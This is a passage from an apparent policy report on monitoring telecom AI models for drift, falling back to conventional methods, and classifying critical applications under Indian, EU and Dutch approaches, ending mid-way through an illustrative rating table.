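| Antenna ports: 32 and 16 | 3.4% to 21.8% (trained on 32, tested on 16) | Mostly 0% to 3.9%, or a gain; up to 9.8% in two submissions |
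| Bandwidth: 5, 10 and 20 MHz | Under 1.3% between 10 and 20 MHz; over 2.5% from 10 to 5 MHz | Mostly 0% to 3.0%, or a gain; 5.4% in one submission |

An antenna port is one or more antennas that the phone sees as a single transmitter. Halving the number of ports changes the size of the model's input, so most companies added padding to make it fit. Changing the bandwidth caused much smaller losses. When companies varied the length of the compressed report, mixed training usually kept the loss below 6%, though two companies saw losses of up to 14.2%.

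Mixed training therefore recovers most of the loss, as long as the mixture includes the setting where the model will be used, as Case 3 assumes. None of the three cases trains a model on several settings and then tests it in a new one, which is what happens when somebody installs the model at an unusual site. Case 2 includes unfamiliar settings, but a model trained in a single setting is probably worse prepared for them than a commercial model would be.

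The largest losses in the draft came from changing the equipment at the other end of the link. A phone has to work with base stations from several makers, whose decoders may differ. Five companies that trained one encoder for use with two to four separately trained decoders saw losses of 38% to 87% compared with a pair trained together. Six others that did the same lost at most 1.6%. 3GPP suggests that the six may have used special measures, such as an extra layer that adapts the encoder to each decoder. A supplier that tested its encoder with only one decoder would not have found this problem.

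These figures show which changes are dangerous better than they show how large the losses will be, because the simulators differ a great deal. In a related task, where the model predicts the channel a few milliseconds ahead, companies compared AI with reusing the last measurement. For phones moving at 30 km/h, the results ranged from a 5.5% loss to a 76.6% gain, even though every company trained and tested its model at the same speed. That spread is larger than any loss in the table. The draft also dates from November 2023, and 3GPP has continued its work on testing. *Proposed update for TR 38.843 with RAN4 part* (2025), from a group that included Ericsson, Huawei and Qualcomm, proposes adding the conclusions of 3GPP's performance group.

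More recently, Huang and colleagues trained a CSI compression model for each of two standard types of urban cell, small street-level cells and larger cells with antennas above the rooftops. They then simulated a move from the first type to the second. Switching to the model trained for the larger cells gave an SGCS about 10% higher than keeping the old one. The result comes from one model design and one pair of environments.

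No published study appears to compare losses in simulations like these with losses of the same models in live networks. 3GPP's draft left open whether its own study needed field data. Operators may have the data for such a comparison, but Agarwal and Nene note that they are often reluctant to disclose AI incidents because of commercial sensitivity and the risk to their reputation. Until someone publishes a comparison, operators can use the simulated losses to decide what to monitor, but not to reliably predict what they will find.

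### From measurement to fallback

3GPP's life-cycle management has five functions: collecting data, training models, storing them, running them, and managing the whole process. The management function decides whether to keep a model, switch to another or return to a conventional method. Huang and colleagues propose dividing management into two loops. A fast controller in the radio network would monitor the model and could immediately switch to another available one, while a slower management system would oversee retraining and approve new models.

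The first step is to obtain a correct answer to compare with the model's output. When the model predicts the channel, the phone can measure the actual channel a moment later. It could then send the network both the prediction and the measurement, calculate the SGCS itself and send only that, or report only whether performance has crossed a threshold. In all three cases, the network decides whether to fall back. A full-precision measurement can take well over 100,000 bits, while an SGCS value takes tens of bits. If the phone sends only the SGCS, however, the network has to rely on the phone maker's calculation.

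Compression is harder to monitor because the phone has the original measurement and the base station has the reconstruction. The phone could run the decoder itself, but Huang and colleagues warn that this would make phones significantly more complex. It could instead use a simpler substitute that only estimates the SGCS. 3GPP proposes testing such substitutes by counting how often their estimates fall within 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1 of the true value. But if the true SGCS is 0.72 and the operator wants to fall back below 0.75, an estimate that is 0.04 too high will leave the failing model in place, even though it is within the 0.05 margin.

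Checking a model can also cancel the savings that justified using it. Suppose a base station has 128 beams, and a model picks the best one after the phone has measured only 16. To find out whether the model chose correctly, the phone has to measure all 128, so checking in every interval would eliminate the saving. If the phone checks in one interval out of 20, it measures an average of 21.6 beams per interval, which is still 83% fewer than without the model.

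The second step is to work out why performance has fallen. A weak signal makes channel predictions less accurate even if the model still suits the site, and switching to a different model would not help. One way to check for this is to calculate what the conventional codebook would have achieved on the same measurements. If the SGCS of both methods has dropped by a similar amount, a weak signal is the more likely cause. If only the AI model's SGCS has dropped, the model probably no longer fits the environment.

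The third step is to act. Switching to another model is fast if a suitable one is ready. However, according to the contribution to 3GPP's performance group, a separate model for every scenario could greatly increase the storage that phones need, and sending models to phones takes time and capacity. Retraining takes longer but can work well. Two companies found that a compression model fine-tuned for a new report length lost at most 2.2% compared with a specialist model. Retraining only one end of the link, though, may leave the encoder and decoder mismatched. In its current work on Release 20, 3GPP uses an identifier to confirm that the two ends were trained with the same reference model or data.

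Falling back to the codebook is the safest option, but it gives up the benefit of AI. Samsung Research's *Large Scale AI CSI Compression for 6G FR3* reports that the company's own AI compression achieved an SGCS about 18% higher than a codebook with reports of the same length. If that advantage held in service, the AI model could lose about 15% of its SGCS before the codebook became the better choice (1 − 1/1.18). With the codebook's SGCS set at 100, such a model would score 114 after the smallest loss in the simulated change from 32 ports to 16, and 92 after the largest. In the first case the operator should keep the model until something better is available, and in the second it should fall back. The figures come from different models and conditions, but the comparison shows why an operator should set its threshold by the fallback's performance and not by the model's own past performance.

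Longer reports are another possible remedy. In results that Futurewei submitted to 3GPP for Release 20, doubling the report from 64 to 128 bits raised the SGCS from 0.62 to 0.72. These figures do not come from a model in the wrong environment, so an operator would have to check whether a longer report helps there too.

Finally, the controller has to avoid switching back and forth. If an SGCS of 0.75 is the threshold for both falling back and returning to AI, small fluctuations in the estimate could make the controller change method every few seconds. Engineers can prevent this by setting a higher threshold for the return, say 0.80. Huang and colleagues consider the choice of such margins an open problem.

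### Detecting a change in the inputs

Correct answers are expensive to collect, so Huang and colleagues propose watching the model's inputs as well. They observe that 3GPP has so far concentrated on outputs. One common statistic for this purpose is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether new loan applicants resemble earlier ones. Engineers sort the inputs into groups and compare each group's share in the training data, p, with its share in recent data, q:

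PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

The sum runs over all the groups, and it is zero if no share has changed. Suppose engineers sort radio channels by the number of strong reflections. In training, 70% of channels had few reflections, 20% had some and 10% had many. In the latest sample from a cell, the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. Then

PSI = (−0.10) × ln(0.60/0.70) + 0 + 0.10 × ln(0.20/0.10) ≈ 0.015 + 0.069 ≈ 0.085

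Whether 0.085 is a warning sign depends on the size of the sample, because random variation alone makes the shares differ a little. If nothing has changed, the measurements are independent and the training set is large, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. With three groups, the probability of a false alarm at a threshold t is about e^(−nt/2). A missed change is a sample whose PSI stays below the threshold even though the shares in the cell really have moved to 60%, 20% and 20%. The approximate error rates are:

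| Channels in the sample | Alarm threshold | False alarms, per check | Missed changes, per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.092 | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.046 | 10% | 18% |
| 400 | 0.046 | 0.01% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold catches more changes but produces more false alarms. A larger sample reduces both missed changes and false alarms but takes longer to collect. If the cell provides 100 independent channels a minute, the first design raises about 14 false alarms a day and detects the change in about two minutes on average. The design with 400 channels raises about one false alarm a month and takes a little over four minutes on average.

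Which design is better depends on the fallback. If every false alarm sends the cell back to the codebook for ten minutes, fourteen alarms a day would keep it there for about a tenth of the time, reducing an average gain of 18% to about 16%. That loss may be worth accepting to notice changes in two minutes. If every alarm instead required an engineer to investigate, the operator would want the slower design.

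The 100 channels should come from 100 different phones, because successive reports from one phone describe almost the same channel.

### Harmless shifts and hidden drift

A change in the inputs can set off an alarm even when the model is performing no worse. In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, SGCS could rise after the move to larger cells even with the mismatched model, because the channels there were simpler and easier to compress. An operator watching only SGCS would have seen an improvement and left the model alone, missing the further 10% that the right model provided. Monitoring the inputs would have revealed the change, but the operator would have been wrong to conclude from it that the service had suffered.

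Inputs can also change in ways that do not matter to the task. A load forecaster will receive unusual phone counts throughout a quiet public holiday, but its forecasts will still be good if it has learned correctly that few phones mean little traffic. An automatic fallback after every input alarm would then waste electricity by keeping unneeded carriers on. It makes more sense for the operator to respond to an input alarm by collecting more correct answers for a while, unless the possible harm is too serious to wait for them.

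Concept drift causes the opposite problem. The model in the earlier example measures 16 beams and predicts the best of 128. If someone puts up a steel billboard that blocks one of the other 112, the 16 measurements look the same as before, so their PSI stays near zero, but the model keeps recommending the blocked beam. The phone would detect this when it tried the beam and found a weak signal. If someone instead took down a billboard and opened up a better beam, the signal on the recommended beam would be as strong as before, and only an occasional measurement of all 128 beams would reveal the better one.

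CSI compression is much less exposed to this problem because the correct output is the input itself. A change in the environment can make channels harder to compress, but it doesn't change the correct output for a given channel. Operators can therefore rely more on input statistics when monitoring compression than when monitoring beam prediction or load forecasting.

### What ITU-T Q.4081 and the O-RAN report recommend

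In January 2026, ITU approved Recommendation ITU-T Q.4081, on monitoring machine learning and AI in future networks. Its supporters, including China Telecom and China Unicom, had argued in ITU's *Methods and metrics for monitoring ML/AI in future networks including IMT-2020* (2023) that no existing standard gave a comprehensive guide to monitoring metrics. According to the Recommendation's summary, ITU's *Methods and metrics for monitoring machine learning/artificial intelligence in future networks* (2026), operators should define which parameters and events to monitor and use the results to decide whether to update a model.

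According to CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks*, the recommendation covers monitoring of four things: the input data, the model's performance, its use of resources such as computing power, and drift. The methods include detecting changes in data patterns, tracking prediction accuracy and looking for anomalies. A framework with layers for data collection, analysis and presentation feeds the results back to the people or systems that manage the network.

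Q.4081 is guidance, so operators do not have to follow it. According to its summary, the choice of monitoring strategy depends on the use case, the data and business needs. This flexibility is sensible, since a monitor for beams has to react within seconds, while one for monthly planning can react more slowly. But, as with the ISO/IEC methods, two operators could both follow the document and set very different thresholds, so a buyer or regulator would need to know those thresholds to compare the operators.

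Thresholds could come from the tests that devices pass before they go on sale. Nokia's *Robust conformance testing framework is a must for AI native cellular systems* recommends that these tests specify how much degradation or drift is acceptable in conditions unlike the training data. An operator could then set its alarm at the same level. Nokia is an interested party because it sells network equipment and helps write the tests, though suppliers would also have to meet any limit the tests set.

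*Principles and Methodologies for AI/ML Testing in Next Generation Networks* (Alavirad, Raghothaman and colleagues, 2024), published by the O-RAN Alliance's research group, covers testing more broadly. Its authors work for Dell, Keysight and VIAVI, the last two of which sell network test equipment, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the Alliance's views. The report recommends tests at every stage, from analysing the problem and checking the training data to monitoring the model in service. Problems at any stage can send engineers back to an earlier one. During monitoring, engineers would regularly test for changes in the inputs and for concept drift, then adapt or retrain the model where necessary.

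Alavirad and colleagues also illustrate a way to monitor a model without correct answers. They used a simulated city street in which most of the receiving vehicles lay along one diagonal of the image. They then made a second set of images with vehicles on the opposite diagonal. Because they had no correct answers for the second set, they compared how certain the model was about its predictions on each set, using a measure called entropy:

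H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. If it assigns 97% to one answer and 1% to each of three others, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If it assigns 25% to all four, the entropy is 2 bits. A rise in average entropy suggests that the model is receiving unfamiliar inputs. But entropy has the same main weakness as the PSI. A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, and the beam model's entropy would not change after the billboard goes up, because its inputs would not change.

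These documents leave much for operators to work out. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *2026.02 IORS* (2026) reports that a speaker told a meeting in February 2026 that standards bodies, including 3GPP, ETSI, the O-RAN Alliance and ITU-T, needed to develop frameworks for validating and testing AI in networks.

### Availability and the delay before detection

The effect of monitoring shows up in availability, the share of time for which a system works as required:

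availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF is the mean time between failures, counted here as working time, and MTTR is the mean time to restore service. For a server that crashes, the two usually cover everything, because staff know about the failure almost at once. An AI model can fail while its server runs normally, and nobody starts to restore the service until somebody notices. The time before detection therefore needs its own term:

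availability = MTBF / (MTBF + detection delay + MTTR)

Suppose a load forecaster becomes unfit for its site once in every 1,000 hours of good service, and switching to a simple rule takes one minute. If the operator noticed immediately, availability would be 99.998%. If it took ten hours to notice, availability would fall to 99.0%. Cutting that delay to one hour would raise availability to 99.9%, while making the switch instantaneous would change almost nothing, so the operator should spend its money on detection.

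The formula also lets suppliers report selectively. A supplier that counts only server crashes could claim 99.998% availability for a forecaster that gives bad forecasts for ten hours at a time. Anyone who publishes a figure for availability or recovery time needs to state what counts as a failure and when timing begins. An operator should also report time spent on the fallback separately, because the network is then working without the benefit for which the operator bought the model.

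Some delay is unavoidable if the monitor has to wait for measurements of the actual load. For example, if a festival crowd arrives at noon, just after the forecasting model has switched off the extra carriers, the first alarm comes at one o'clock, when thousands of people have already had a poor connection for an hour.

### Limiting the harm before an alarm

This kind of monitoring detects harm only after it has begun, so operators can first run a new model in shadow. The model receives live data and makes its decisions, but the old method continues to control the carriers. After eight weeks, engineers can count how often the new model would have switched off a carrier that people turned out to need. 3GPP mentions a similar idea, in which the phone or the network monitors the performance of several candidate models before choosing one.

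Shadow operation tests the model on the operator's own sites without putting customers at risk, which neither a laboratory nor a public dataset can do. However, it covers only the conditions that occur during the trial, so eight weeks in winter would miss the traffic from a summer festival. The new model's decisions are also not carried out, so engineers cannot see how the network would respond to them. For example, switching off a carrier would move its users to neighbouring cells, which might make the forecasts for those cells wrong.

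A staged release covers part of the second gap. The operator lets the model control a few sites, watches them closely and then extends the release. Suppose the model causes serious trouble at 2% of an operator's 10,000 sites. If the operator starts with 150 sites chosen at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them is a bad one (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰), and the trouble affects an average of three sites instead of 200. A random sample can easily miss rare types of site. If only 0.1% of sites are near a festival ground, there is an 86% chance that the first 150 will include none. The operator should therefore add some of these sites deliberately and keep the first stage running until an event has taken place there.

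Neither method protects against a change that arrives after the release is complete. Operators usually know when an event such as a festival will take place, so they can fall back in advance by taking the forecaster out of control that morning and leaving every carrier on until the crowd has gone. This uses extra electricity for a few days. They can also set a limit outside the model, for example a rule that no carrier may switch off while more than 2,000 phones are attached to the site. Such a rule acts before the forecast is wrong because it depends on a current measurement, not on the outcome of the forecast.

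Unplanned events remain a problem. For example, a motorway closure can strand thousands of drivers beside a rural mast where the model does not take phone counts as an input. The harm then lasts at least as long as it takes to detect the problem and restore service. Hourly monitoring is enough if the operator can tolerate an hour of slow connections, but an hour is too long if the stranded drivers need to call an ambulance. In that case, the operator should not let the model switch off capacity at the mast without a limit that works independently of the model.

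## Which telecom applications count as critical

A critical application is a use of AI whose failure would cause serious harm or serious loss of service. Regulators have to turn this definition into a rule specific enough for a supplier to tell whether, for example, its load forecaster is critical.

The rule for classifying an application as critical determines which systems need testing, how strict the tests are and who pays for them. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, has most of the duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that providers must manage the risks of the specific product, document it in detail, assess whether it conforms and register it in an EU database. The operator using the system has lighter duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it. India's rules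 on critical telecom infrastructure put the duties on the operator instead.

The difference matters because operators buy much of their AI inside other equipment. In comments recorded by BEREC (2023), the body of European telecom regulators, the operator associations GSMA and ETNO argued that telecom AI should not generally count as high-risk. They said that operators may not fully control AI embedded in network hardware, that existing rules already cover network security, and that staff often supervise the systems. The first argument has more to do with who should test the AI than with whether it should be tested.

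### Drawing the line by infrastructure

Section 22(3) of India's Telecommunications Act 2023 allows the central government to declare all or part of a telecom network to be Critical Telecommunication Infrastructure. The test is whether disruption would have a "debilitating impact on national security, economy, public health or safety of the nation". The Government of India's *Telecommunications (Critical Telecommunication Infrastructure) Rules, 2024* (2024) repeat this test.

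The rules cover all software used in a designated network, though they do not mention AI. The operator must list its hardware, its software and whatever depends on the infrastructure, keep supply chain records, and maintain a register that grades the risks to each element. It must report security incidents within six hours. Hardware and software must also meet the applicable specifications and testing requirements of TEC or the National Centre for Communication Security. This could make TEC's planned robustness standard compulsory inside designated networks even if it stays voluntary elsewhere, but it is unclear whether a voluntary rating would count as an applicable requirement.

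Before upgrading designated infrastructure, operators must apply to the government and include their test reports. If the government does not respond within 14 days, the operator may go ahead. Routine software updates "aimed to incrementally improve performance or security" are exempt, which probably covers a supplier's monthly retraining of a forecaster. Because the exemption depends on an update's aim, not its effect, a retraining meant to reduce the average error could be exempt even if it made festival forecasts worse.

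Designation makes clear to operators which networks the rules cover, but it treats very different uses alike. In a designated network, a model that schedules mast inspections could face the same upgrade procedure as one that routes emergency calls. None of these duties apply to a model outside a designated network, even if it can switch off a village's only mast, because losing one village's coverage is unlikely to debilitate the nation.

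*AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the laws of ten countries and found that telecom regulations took little account of AI, even though it increasingly supports critical network operations.

### Drawing the line by function

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, and point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the six kinds of infrastructure covered: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Public telecom networks fall under critical digital infrastructure, which the Act defines by reference to a 2022 directive on critical entities. For a telecom supplier, high-risk status under point 2 therefore depends on whether its product is a safety component.

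Recital 55, which explains point 2 in the Act's preamble, defines safety components narrowly. They directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or the health and safety of people and property, but the infrastructure can function without them. Examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Components used solely for cybersecurity do not count. On this reading, AI that detects fires in an equipment room is a safety component, but AI that routes all the network's traffic may not be, because the network needs routing to function.

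The formal definition in Article 3(14) is wider and covers any component that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's reading, AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component, whatever its maker calls it, because a failure could produce carbon monoxide. AI in most smart-home appliances is not, because its failure would only cause discomfort or higher bills.

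By the same reasoning, the energy-saving forecaster could be a safety component if its failure could stop somebody from calling an ambulance. But the Commission was discussing products, and the word "directly" in recital 55 counts against applying that reasoning to infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, another law firm's analysis, calls the infrastructure category in the draft guidelines a "narrow gateway". The forecaster probably falls outside that category, though a supplier could not be sure.

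Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list in Annex III is exhaustive, and a system's intended purpose, as its provider defines it, determines whether the system is on the list. Adding a human supervisor does not change that purpose. A provider can exempt a listed system in four situations: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares material for an assessment. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but cannot use it for systems that profile people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that the guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

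None of these duties apply yet. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the deadline for Annex III systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. McCann FitzGerald adds that systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A supplier that puts a high-risk system into service in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. If the supplier retrains its model every month, the exemption will depend on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

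### Drawing the line by consequence

A third approach is to estimate how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. The Dutch telecom regulator commissioned advice on this from the consultancy Dialogic, whose report by van der Vorst, Jelicic and colleagues (2020), in *Managing AI use in telecom infrastructures*, starts from an established formula for risk:

risk = probability × exposure × effect

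Each factor has a fixed scale. A probability of 1 means "unlikely, but possible in the long term", an exposure of 10 means constant exposure, and an effect of 15 means somebody dies. Multiplying these gives 150, a moderate risk that calls for simple measures. If the product is above 320, the operator should consider stopping the activity.

Van der Vorst and colleagues adapt the method to telecom AI by scoring four characteristics from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. Autonomy and predictability affect how likely a harmful event is, while damage and scope affect how serious it would be. Each characteristic has two or three criteria. Some of their scores for three applications are:

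| Criterion | Power management | Predictive maintenance | Detection of anomalies and malicious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns without supervision | 1–6 | 6–10 | 10 |
| Lacks validation | 1–10 | 10 | 10 |
| Acts without human approval | 7 | 1–4 | 10 |
| Lacks transparency | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Can take many kinds of action | 2–5 | 2 | 2–5 |
| Affects a large part of the network | 5 | 10 | 5–10 |

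The ranges are wide because the scores depend heavily on the particular product. A power management system scores 1 for validation if its developers have tested it thoroughly and 10 if they haven't tested it at all. Robustness tests would therefore help to place a system on the scale, and they are also one of the duties that follow from its place.

The scoring has weaknesses. In all 14 applications in the full table, the score for acting without approval is the same as the score for how the output is used, which comes under damage, so the model in effect counts autonomy twice. The score for redundancy is 5–7 in all 14, so it does not help distinguish them. Van der Vorst and colleagues call the scoring a first step, give the criteria no weights and set no level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The scores also describe the technology of 2020.

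Their more lasting advice is that a regulator should first decide what people ought to be able to rely on the network for. Their example is the emergency button on Dutch police and fire brigade radios, which officers use to call colleagues for help. If a country wants such services to run on ordinary mobile networks, it has to accept less risk from the AI in those networks than it would if people used the networks mainly for entertainment.

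Any definition of "critical" based on consequences also needs a threshold. Under the AI Act's incident reporting rules, a disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible", which Agarwal and Nene argue is too high a threshold for telecoms. If a faulty model cut off two million people for eight hours and service then returned to normal, an operator could argue that the disruption, though serious, was reversible and did not need reporting unless it had also caused a death or some other listed harm.

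### Four applications compared

The three approaches classify the same applications differently. Classifications marked with an asterisk are interpretations of the texts, and a regulator or court could disagree with them.

| Application | By infrastructure (India) | By function (EU) | By consequence (Dutch criteria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier shutdown for energy saving | If it runs in a designated network | Probably not* | If it can block emergency calls or trigger further shutdowns* |
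| Emergency call routing | If it runs in a designated network | Yes if it classifies the calls; unclear if it only chooses their path* | Yes* |
| Spam filtering | If it runs in a designated network | No* | Usually not, but yes if it can block public warnings* |
| Predictive maintenance | If it runs in a designated network | Probably not, unless it guards against fire or similar dangers* | If it has replaced routine inspections* |

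India's answer is the same in every row because it depends on the network, not the AI. The government could distinguish between the cases by designating only part of a network, such as the equipment that handles emergency calls.

Emergency call routing is the easiest application to classify as critical, but its status under the EU AI Act depends on what the model does. Point 5(d) of Annex III covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending help, which clearly includes a model that ranks calls by urgency. It may not cover a model that only finds a working connection to the nearest emergency centre, even though that model's failure could be just as deadly. Such a model might still qualify as a safety component under point 2.

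The approaches disagree most about spam filters. In a designated Indian network, a major upgrade to a spam filter could need government approval, while in the EU the filter would probably not be high-risk at all. The Dutch study does not score spam filters, but its closest category, malicious traffic detection, gets the highest possible score for acting without approval. Van der Vorst and colleagues give the example of a detector trained on older traffic that blocks a new browser because it sends data in an unfamiliar way. A similar mistake by a spam filter would usually be a nuisance, but it could be dangerous if the blocked messages were flood warnings.

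### When a small failure spreads

Van der Vorst and colleagues describe how saving electricity at one site could bring down a large part of a network. A power management model finds no users near a base station and switches it off. Then a system that records which stations are neighbours fails. Other stations now seem to have less traffic than they really do, so the model switches those off too.

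How far this goes depends on R, the average number of further shutdowns that each shutdown causes. If R stays constant and is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

With R at 0.5, one mistaken shutdown leads to two in total, and with R at 0.9 it leads to ten. If R is 1 or more, the shutdowns could continue until no stations are left or they reach a limit. The model's accuracy could be the same in all these cases, so testing the model alone would not reveal the difference. Engineers could estimate R by switching off stations in a simulated network and counting how many others shut down as a result.

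The EU's approach could easily miss this problem. The Commission's draft treats AI systems that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, which stops suppliers from avoiding the rules by splitting a product into parts. But neither saving electricity nor keeping a list of neighbours is a high-risk purpose, so combining them probably does not create one. India's requirement to list dependencies would at least give an engineer a reason to look for the problem, though only in a designated network.

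A limit outside the model can change whether an application counts as critical. For example, if the network never allows more than 5% of the carriers in a district to be off at once, the worst case is much smaller. It is reasonable to take that limit into account when classifying the model, provided that someone has tested the limit and the model cannot override it.

Using one model at thousands of sites creates a similar problem without any chain reaction. For example, forecasting errors might cut service at each of 10,000 sites in 0.1% of hours. If the errors are independent, about 10 sites are down in a typical hour and almost never more than 25. If the errors all come from a shared flaw that appears under the same conditions everywhere, all 10,000 sites could fail in the same hour after 999 hours without trouble. The average is the same, but when every site fails at once, people cannot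 switch to a neighbouring mast.

Assessing one site at a time would give both networks the same score, so the unit of assessment should be all the sites that run the same version of a model. Backup copies do not help much, because identical models make the same mistake on the same input, as van der Vorst and colleagues point out. They recommend using a different design, or perhaps an older version, as the backup. BEREC is also concerned that many connected devices may depend on a single AI system, since a malfunction could affect the load on the whole network.

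### Advice that staff always follow

A predictive maintenance tool may only recommend repairs, leaving the decision to an engineer. GSMA and ETNO treat such supervision as a reason for lighter rules, and the Dutch scores reflect the same view, with only 1–4 for acting without approval. But van der Vorst and colleagues also warn that people pay less attention as they come to trust a system, so a tool that only advises becomes, in their terms, one that acts by itself.

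The damage an advisory tool can do depends partly on how often engineers catch its mistakes. If the tool gives bad advice in 5% of cases and engineers catch nine out of ten mistakes, they act on bad advice in 0.5% of cases. If they catch only two out of ten after a year of mostly good advice, the figure rises to 4%, eight times as high, even though the tool has not changed. An operator could measure how often engineers catch mistakes by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows to be wrong and recording whether anybody objects before the repair begins.

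Supervision also doesn't help when a tool fails to recommend action. In another example from the Dutch study, a tool uses moisture sensors in the ground to predict when cables will corrode. One sensor breaks and keeps sending the same reading, so the tool doesn't flag the danger. Engineers have no recommendation to review, and the operator discovers a corroded cable too late.

If an AI tool fails to warn of a cable fault, the operator is no worse off than before it had the tool, as long as it still inspects its cables as often. If it has cut inspections to save money, it now relies mainly on the tool, and a missed warning has more serious consequences. An assessor should therefore ask what the operator stopped doing when it introduced the tool.

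The Commission's position on human involvement avoids some of these difficulties, because a listed system stays on the list even if a human approval step is added. A tool that makes a specific recommendation about a case also cannot use the exemption for preparatory tasks. However, this only helps with listed systems, and most maintenance tools are probably not listed.

### Uses that become critical later

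A system can also become critical after it enters service, for instance when the operator gives it a new use. An operator might buy a general-purpose language model to answer questions about bills and later use it to sort emergency calls. According to Data Protection Report, an organisation that puts a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, including the documentation and the conformity assessment. However, an operator may struggle to document a model that it did not build.

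In other cases the system's job stays the same but its circumstances change. The police might move from their own radio network to a commercial one, or an operator might close an old 2G network that people could still use for calls when newer equipment failed. Failures of an energy-saving forecaster would then be much more serious, even though the forecaster itself hadn't changed. Its intended purpose would still be to save electricity, so its EU classification would probably stay the same. India's government could then designate the network, but it would first have to notice the change.

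The practical solution is to list the changes that should require a new assessment, including a new purpose, more freedom for the AI to act without approval, a large increase in the number of sites, the loss of a fallback, and new users such as hospitals or emergency services. The operator usually learns of these changes first, so it should be required to report them even if the supplier did the original assessment.

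### A fixed list or case-by-case assessment

The main argument for a fixed list is that a supplier can find out whether its product is critical before it spends money on development, and every operator and regulator gets the same answer. The Commission's draft similarly notes that Annex III has a uniform effect in all EU countries. A list also makes it harder for a company to argue that its product doesn't need testing.

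Critics can reply that a list creates certainty about the wrong thing, because it covers a name or a purpose when the danger may depend on the site. It also reflects what worried its drafters when they wrote it, and Annex III can change only through a formal procedure. Suppliers may also describe their products in whatever terms keep them off the list. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) warns that disclaimers and narrow descriptions will not keep a system off the list if people are realistically going to use it for a high-risk purpose. But that does not help with an energy-saving model, whose supplier can describe it honestly and still leave out the main danger.

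Case-by-case assessment is more accurate because it can account for the village with only one mast, the limit outside the model and the inspections that an operator has stopped. But careful assessors may disagree. In the earlier risk calculation, an assessor who considered a fatal failure "unlikely, but possible in the long term" arrived at 150. One who called it "unusual, but possible" would use a probability of 3 instead of 1 and get 450, which is high enough to consider stopping the activity. An operator doing its own assessment has a financial reason to prefer the first description.

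Supporters of assessment can answer that published criteria and audits of a random sample would reduce these differences. TEC has some experience with risk assessment, which is the first step in its fairness standard. Incident records could also replace some of the guesses about probability, though not soon, because serious failures are rare.

The two methods also differ in how much work they require. In an invented example, 10 of 100 AI systems are critical. A list identifies 7 of them but also includes 15 harmless systems. Assessment identifies 9 and includes only 5 harmless ones, but takes 10 days for each of the 100 systems. If a full robustness test takes 50 days, the list leads to 22 tests and 1,100 days of work. Assessment leads to 14 tests and a total of 1,700 days, including the assessments. The extra 600 days find two more critical systems, which is worthwhile if either could block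 emergency calls across a city, but not if the worst they could do is slow down video for an evening.

A short list of critical applications, combined with assessment of everything else, would avoid much of this work. The list could contain AI that handles emergency calls or can remove the last layer of coverage at a site, and central controllers that can reconfigure a large part of the network. Their failure is serious enough that there is little point in debating its probability. For other systems, a few questions about scale, dependencies and autonomy could show which ones need a full assessment. The festival forecaster would be on the list only if it could switch off the basic layer of coverage. If the network prevented that, the operator would still have to assess what happens when a crowd overloads the layer that remains.

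## Whether test results can be combined into one rating

Tests of a forecaster produce results in different units, such as the share of correct decisions in a crowd, the number of tampering attempts that got through, and the hours of downtime in a year. An operator choosing between two products may find that each is better on some measures. A single rating would simplify the choice, but its designer has to decide how far good uptime can make up for bad forecasts, and that decision can determine which product ranks higher.

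### An illustrative rating

The scheme below is only an illustration. No standards body has adopted it, and its numbers are invented. It rates two energy-saving forecasters, A and B, in six steps:

1. The assessor states the operating conditions, in this case rural and suburban sites with up to 5,000 phones per cell.
2. The assessor sets the criticality tier, which determines how many tests the products must take. The network prevents both forecasters from switching off the basic layer of coverage, so they go in the middle of three tiers.
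3. The assessor chooses a test for each component of the rating. For input shift, the forecasters run on recorded festival hours. For integrity, testers make 100 attempts to alter the data, the model or the software. For reliability, an operator logs downtime during a year-long pilot.
4. The assessor converts each result into a score from 0 to 1.
5. The assessor combines the scores by a published rule.
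6. The assessor publishes the rating with an uncertainty range and the conditions that end it, such as a new model version, a drift alarm or the passing of a year.

Step 4 could use a simple linear scale:

score = (result − floor) / (target − floor)

Results below the floor score 0. For input shift, suppose the floor is 50% correct decisions and the target is 100%. For integrity, the score is the share of alterations that the defences block or detect. For reliability, 20 hours of downtime a year scores 0 and no downtime scores 1.

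| Component | Result, A | Result, B | Score, A | Score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | 81% correct | 90% correct | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Integrity | 90 of 100 stopped | 81 of 100 stopped | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Reliability | 1 hour down | 3.6 hours down | 0.95 | 0.82 |

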